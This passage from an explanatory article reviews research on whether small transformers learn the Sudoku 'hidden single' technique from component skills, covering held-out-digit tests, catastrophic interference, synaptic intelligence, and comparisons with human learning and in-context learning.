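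Nam later worked on a way to test causes inside the network itself. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and can focus on different tokens. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) multiply each head's output by an adjustable number between 0 and 1, called a gate, leaving the network's weights unchanged. They adjust the gates so that the network predicts the correct text as well as possible, once with a slight push towards 1 and once with a slight push towards 0. If a head's gate stays near 1 both times, the head helps with the task, and if it stays near 0 both times, the head interferes. If the gate moves in the direction of the push each time, the head is irrelevant to the task.

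They tried this on four Llama 3 language models, and switching heads off changed performance as the gates predicted. About 53 percent of heads helped with mathematics, compared with 26 percent for a syntax task. Many heads helped in one run of the method but not in others, which suggests that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. The method identifies which heads matter but not what they compute. For example, it could show which heads the Sudoku network uses to check for a 4, but finding out that they depend on the eleventh token would take a further experiment.

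Even switching off a single attention head can give misleading results. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) points out that a common method disturbs the combined output of all the heads in a layer. It recommends comparing the effect with that of switching off other heads in the same layer, using data that wasn't used to choose the head.

### How new the held-out puzzles were

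The held-out puzzles were new to the networks only as hidden singles. The networks had already practised listing the cells of every column in the full-house task and checking cells for all six digits in the can-contain task. The test required them to combine these skills in a way they had not practised. Their success is an achievement, since the networks trained on the technique alone could not extend it to the held-out puzzles, but it leaves open how general the skills were. A network could pass the test by learning a separate check for each of the six digits rather than one procedure that works for any digit. Distinguishing these possibilities would require leaving a digit out of the can-contain task as well, which Nam and colleagues did not try.

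Other experiments suggest that practising the components does not always suffice. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) found that language models also had to practise a skill within larger problems before they could use it reliably in new and deeper ones. The Sudoku networks did not need this for the held-out digits, perhaps because the procedure stayed the same and only the digit changed. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained three-layer transformers to apply sequences of simple operations, such as sorting letters or picking out vowels. Accuracy on new sequences fell steadily as the operations appeared in less familiar positions or next to less familiar operations, even when the networks wrote out each step. This fits the problem with the prompts, where the networks had learned the digit but had seen it in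 the wrong place.

The networks also had an easier task than the human participants, because they only had to verify a digit given in the prompt, while people had to choose from nine. The difference is limited, because people were also shown the goal cell and the house, and a program could run the network once for each digit and look for a "yes". But the networks were not trained to decide which technique to use or where to apply it, which solving a whole Sudoku requires.

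The networks also never had to carry out a longer procedure than the one they had learned, since there were always five cells to check. Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, tested longer procedures with chains of arithmetic in which some values depend on others. Transformers that wrote out their steps solved problems with up to 32 values, the limit in training, almost perfectly, but could not handle many more than 40. Altabaa and colleagues achieved near-perfect results with up to 128 values by changing the design. Their network applies the same layers repeatedly, with more rounds for deeper problems, and training corrects its internal state after each round. The network also converts that state into discrete symbols between rounds and is trained to recover from errors.

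This result partly supports both sides of the dispute over built-in structure. The network learned its arithmetic from examples, but its designers supplied separate slots for variables, values and operations, and training guided it towards a particular algorithm. Nam and colleagues built less into their transformer, but they too divided the technique into steps and chose component tasks to match. They also kept training it on the component tasks until the end, so their results do not show whether a network that had already mastered those tasks could learn the technique without practising them further.

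## Networks that learn the components first and the technique afterwards

Unlike the 2022 networks, the human solvers could transfer the technique without also practising its component skills, such as listing the cells of a row. In 2023, Abdool and colleagues therefore stopped mixing the tasks. They also thought that mixing them wasted data.

Each network now learned one task at a time, with 40,000 gradient updates on the full-house task, then 30,000 on the can-contain task and finally 50,000 on hidden singles. The examples for the two component tasks covered all digits and houses, but the hidden-single examples left some out. Abdool and colleagues counted the training as successful only if all ten runs, each with a different random start, reached 90 percent accuracy on the held-out puzzles.

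Learning one task at a time risks catastrophic interference, in which training on a new task damages what a network learned before. If the hidden singles never involve rows, no example corrects the network when it starts to lose its ability to list the cells of a row. Even with only two digits held out, the basic network's accuracy on them peaked at a median of 58.7 percent and fell to 37.8 percent by the end, although it learned the technique perfectly for the other four digits. Token position is unlikely to be the main cause, since all the 2023 networks used the sorted random labels that had largely solved that problem.

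### Changes to the network

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers. Abdool and colleagues lengthened these lists from 90 numbers to 252, which gave the network about 2.5 times as many weights. In some versions they offset this increase by making all three layers share the same weights.

They also changed how the network handled digits and the grid. In the basic network, a 3 in the prompt and a 3 in the grid had separate representations, and the network had to learn that they were the same digit. The new version used the same representation in both places. It also processed the grid with a separate board encoder, so the grid and the text no longer competed for the same weights. For each cell, the encoder produced one list of numbers that attention used to find the cell and another that held the information to pass on.

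The last change was synaptic intelligence, a method that Zenke, Poole and Ganguli introduced in 2017 to protect weights that mattered for earlier tasks. While a network learns a task, the method keeps track of how much the changes to each weight reduce the error. On the next task, training minimizes

error on the new task + *c* Σₖ Ωₖ(θₖ − θₖ*)²

where θₖ is the current value of weight *k*, θₖ* is its value at the end of the previous task, and Ωₖ is its estimated importance for earlier tasks. Moving an important weight is costly, while an unimportant one can change freely. The constant *c*, here 0.15, sets the overall strength of the penalty. For comparison, Abdool and colleagues trained other networks with a lower learning rate at each new stage, which slows down all the weights alike.

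### The test with four digits and all rows held out

For the hardest test, the networks trained only on hidden singles in columns and boxes, with 1 or 2 as the proposed digit. The test puzzles used rows, the digits 3 to 6, or both. All the networks in the table had the larger dimension.

| Protection of earlier skills | Other changes | Median peak accuracy | Median final accuracy | Runs that reached 90% |
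|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | None | 60.5% | 36.0% | 0 of 10 |
| Synaptic intelligence | None | 98.2% | 93.6% | 6 of 10 |
| Synaptic intelligence | Layers share weights | 87.9% | 77.0% | 2 of 10 |
| Synaptic intelligence | Shared digits and board encoder | 100% | 98.7% | 10 of 10 |
| Synaptic intelligence | All of these | 90.2% | 82.1% | 5 of 10 |

The best combination did not share weights between layers. It took an average of 104 updates to reach 90 percent accuracy, and its median accuracy was 97.4 percent on puzzles that were new in both digit and direction. Synaptic intelligence made the largest difference. A network with all the other changes, but protected only by a lower learning rate instead of synaptic intelligence, got 3 percent of those puzzles right.

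These scores are far below the 50 percent or so that guessing yes or no should give. With a lower learning rate and no other changes, the larger network scored just 2.4 percent on row puzzles with familiar digits. Abdool and colleagues do not define accuracy, but in 2022 Nam and colleagues reported two measures, one for the final answer and a stricter one for the entire output, including every intermediate step. The 2023 figures almost certainly use the stricter measure. A network that listed the cells of the wrong house would then fail nearly every puzzle, even if its final answer happened to be right. The best network's 98.7 percent is therefore more impressive, and the weak scores are not comparable with the 50 percent that the 2022 networks got for final answers on held-out digits.

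The count of successful runs seems to be based on each run's peak accuracy, which makes it more generous than the stated standard suggests. In the test with two held-out digits, one combination has eight successful runs out of ten, although its median final accuracy was only 72.6 percent. The best network in the hardest test probably also meets the standard at the end of training, but its average final accuracy was 95.7 percent, so at least one run must have ended several points below the median.

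The weaker networks often learned to transfer and then lost the ability, so the difference between their peak and final accuracy matters. They usually reached high accuracy on held-out puzzles within 200 to 1,000 updates, then declined as they kept training on the restricted set. The combination that ended at 72.6 percent had peaked at 96.5 percent. Its accuracy on familiar kinds of puzzle was 100 percent, so researchers would have needed the held-out puzzles to know when to stop training.

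Interference could plausibly explain the decline, and the success of synaptic intelligence supports this explanation. But Abdool and colleagues did not report how well the networks still did the component tasks at the end. A network might still be able to list the cells of a row when given a full-house prompt, but no longer use that skill when given a hidden-single prompt.

It is also hard to draw general lessons about network design from these results. Sharing weights between layers helped without synaptic intelligence, but hurt performance in the hardest test with it. Synaptic intelligence prevented the smaller network from learning the technique at all, even for familiar digits. Abdool and colleagues expect such interactions to vary from task to task. They also admit that the changes to the digits and the grid seem tailored to Sudoku, which is awkward for researchers who object to building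 in structure. With the shared digits, the network does not have to learn that the 3 in an instruction refers to the 3s in the grid, though sharing does not make all digits interchangeable.

### How much practice the networks needed

At 192 examples per update, 104 updates come to about 20,000 hidden singles. Most human solvers needed ten puzzles or fewer, so the network used roughly 2,000 times as many examples. This ratio counts only the people who became solvers. Two-thirds of participants never did, whereas all ten runs of the best network succeeded. But the network received the correct output for every cell in every example, while people saw explanations during practice only when they made a mistake.

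The network had also been through the component stages, whose 70,000 updates amount to about 13.4 million presentations. Many of these were presumably repeats, since the 2022 study used only 30,000 examples of each component task. This training isn't comparable to a Sudoku lesson, because the network started with random weights and had to learn from these examples what a row is, what the words in the prompt refer to and how to give its answers. Adults learned the equivalents over many years, from reading, counting and using tables and calendars.

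Thirteen years of school, with 180 six-hour days a year, last about 50 million seconds. To match the network, a pupil would have to do a component exercise about every four seconds throughout. The network therefore had far more practice in these two skills than any person gets, so a lack of such practice cannot explain why it needed so many hidden singles. But a pupil's experience is much more varied. It includes thousands of occasions when somebody explains how to do something and the pupil then has to do it, whereas the network had no way to benefit from an explanation.

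### Instructions, plans and goals

In 2021, Nam and McClelland had already proposed that people gradually learn how to learn from instructions and explanations. On this view, networks need practice on many different tasks, with explanations in their input, and training on more Sudoku puzzles would be a poor substitute.

McClelland developed the idea in *Capturing advanced human cognitive abilities with deep neural networks* (2022). He starts from the premise that logic and mathematics are cultural inventions that people learn to use through education. Networks would therefore need a similar education and would also have to learn to pursue explicit goals. He illustrates this with a puzzle in which each row, column and outlined region must contain two crosses, and no two crosses may touch. Someone who sees that a region lies entirely within one column can infer that the rest of that column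 has no crosses. This may suggest the useful subgoal of marking all the cells that must stay empty, and the person can then explain that subgoal to someone else.

The Sudoku networks do nothing like this, because the prompt specifies what to check. McClelland also doubts that better training will be enough. He notes that goal-directed behaviour in people depends on a network of frontal and parietal brain regions, and he thinks artificial networks may need new designs beyond the transformer. His view that reasoning is learned therefore allows for a good deal of built-in machinery, as long as that machinery is not specific to one kind of problem.

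Some evidence suggests that stating the abstract steps of a solution helps. For *Learning to Reason With Relational Abstractions* (2022), Nam, Ren and colleagues asked people to annotate about 9,000 school maths problems with the relation behind each step, such as "the number of remaining eggs times the price per egg gives the day's earnings". They then trained GPT-2, an early language model, on most of these problems. The largest version of GPT-2 solved 23 percent of new problems after learning to write only equations, and 28 percent after learning to write either relations or equations, depending on the prompt. When the researchers supplied the correct relations, it solved 66 percent. When they supplied guiding questions instead, such as "How many eggs does Janet sell?", it solved only 37 percent.

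The jump to 66 percent is weak evidence that networks can learn from instruction, because the correct relations already contain the plan for the problem, and the model only has to fill in the numbers and do the arithmetic. Having a model write its own plan can lower its accuracy. In a second task, converting quantities between invented units, accuracy was 83.5 percent when the model named the relevant units just before each calculation. It fell to 72.5 percent when the model first had to write out the whole chain of units, probably because mistakes in the chain caused errors in later steps.

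### Learning from the current input and storing the result

Abdool and colleagues suggest another way to close the gap. A network could first learn a technique through in-context learning, from a few examples in its current input. It could then store what it learned in a fast memory, like the hippocampus, and gradually transfer that to its weights. They take the idea of two memory systems from a theory that McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly published in 1995. In that theory, the hippocampus stores experiences quickly and replays them, so that the neocortex, which learns more slowly, can learn them mixed with other material.

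This proposal therefore also involves mixing, but the mixing comes from the learner's own memory. This complicates the claim that people learn without rehearsing earlier skills, since the brain may rehearse some of them unnoticed. However, slow consolidation cannot explain much of the human result, because solvers transferred the technique within a single session.

McClelland has since tested parts of this proposal with Andrew Lampinen of Google DeepMind. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared in-context learning with fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further and changes its weights. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash descriptions of fictional celebrities in which the name always came first, then asked it to pick the name that matched a description. The model was almost always right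 when the descriptions were in its input, but almost always wrong when it had been fine-tuned on them.

The experiment closest to the Sudoku studies used an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions. For example, 3ˣ becomes x³, and "sin" becomes "meep". The examples showed the rules in some combinations, and the model had to apply them in others. With few examples, in-context learning generally did better than fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues call this experiment preliminary, and scored answers by their overlap with the correct text, which gives credit for partly wrong answers. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, found that fine-tuning worked better than in-context learning on artificial languages when the test material came from the same language as the examples.

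Lampinen and colleagues also tried a step that resembles consolidation. They had a model draw inferences from the material in its input, then added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. This greatly improved transfer to new questions, and fine-tuning sometimes did better than in-context learning. The step requires extra computation during training, and somebody has to guess which inferences will be useful later.

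A fast memory could avoid the guesswork by keeping the original experience until the network needs it. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) tested this with codebooks that translate one set of symbols into another. Their network saw every codebook in full, but some entries never came up in its encoding exercises. It could recite these entries, and it could encode with them when the codebook was in its input, but it almost always failed to do so without the codebook. The Sudoku networks had a similar problem with held-out digits, which they could check in one task but not in another.

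When the researchers put the relevant earlier material back into the input, the network used the unpractised entries very well, but only if its training had included examples it could solve using other information in the same input. Otherwise, its accuracy on these entries was about 6 percent. This supports the idea that learners have to learn how to use what they are given. However, the researchers chose the right material for the network, so the experiment leaves out a difficult part of remembering. In a more complex task, finding objects in a maze, the same help improved performance but left it far from perfect.

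Interference may be less of a problem for large models. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, a post on Lampinen's blog, argues that earlier research exaggerated the problem by studying small networks, and that size and broad prior training both reduce it. The 2023 Sudoku networks were small and had no prior training, which may be partly why they needed synaptic intelligence. Increasing their dimension alone raised median peak accuracy with two held-out digits only from 58.7 to 59.1 percent, but the larger network was still tiny. According to the post, the unsolved problem is how to carry over what a model learns in context to later tasks. Models can write themselves notes, retrieve documents or train on their own inferences, but no single method works in every case.

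### Current language models and McClelland's view

Language models have improved too quickly for published Sudoku scores to be a good guide to what they can do. Mikhail Doroshenko's newsletter reported in March 2026 that GPT-5 led Sudoku-Bench with 25.7 percent of the 9×9 puzzles solved, but OpenAI has released much stronger models since. The benchmark also requires solvers to work out which deduction to make and where, whereas the Sudoku networks received this information in the prompt. According to its developer, Sakana AI, the benchmark ranges from simple Sudokus to puzzles with unusual rules that demand reasoning not found in other puzzles.

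To test whether a language model can learn a procedure from a short lesson and extend it, which is Nam and McClelland's question, researchers need a procedure that was not in the model's training data, such as the invented rules for mathematical expressions. Explanations of the hidden single almost certainly were in the training data, so even a perfect score on it would not show that the model can do this.

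In 2025, McClelland and the psychologist Gaurav Suri published *The Emergent Mind*, a book on how neural networks give rise to intelligence in people and machines. McClelland said in an interview with the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences that people are "still smarter than our machines in many ways". His main example, which he gave in a podcast from Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, is that language models train on about 100,000 times as much language as a person could experience in a lifetime. He said nobody yet understands how the brain learns so efficiently, though he sees promise in new ideas about how the connections between neurons change.

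The figure of 100,000 covers everything a language model learns, so it corresponds more to the 13.4 million component presentations than to the 20,000 hidden singles. After this training, a model may need only a few examples in its input to learn a new procedure. People also learn new procedures quickly only after years of other learning. The efficiency of the earlier learning and the efficiency of learning a new procedure need separate measurements.
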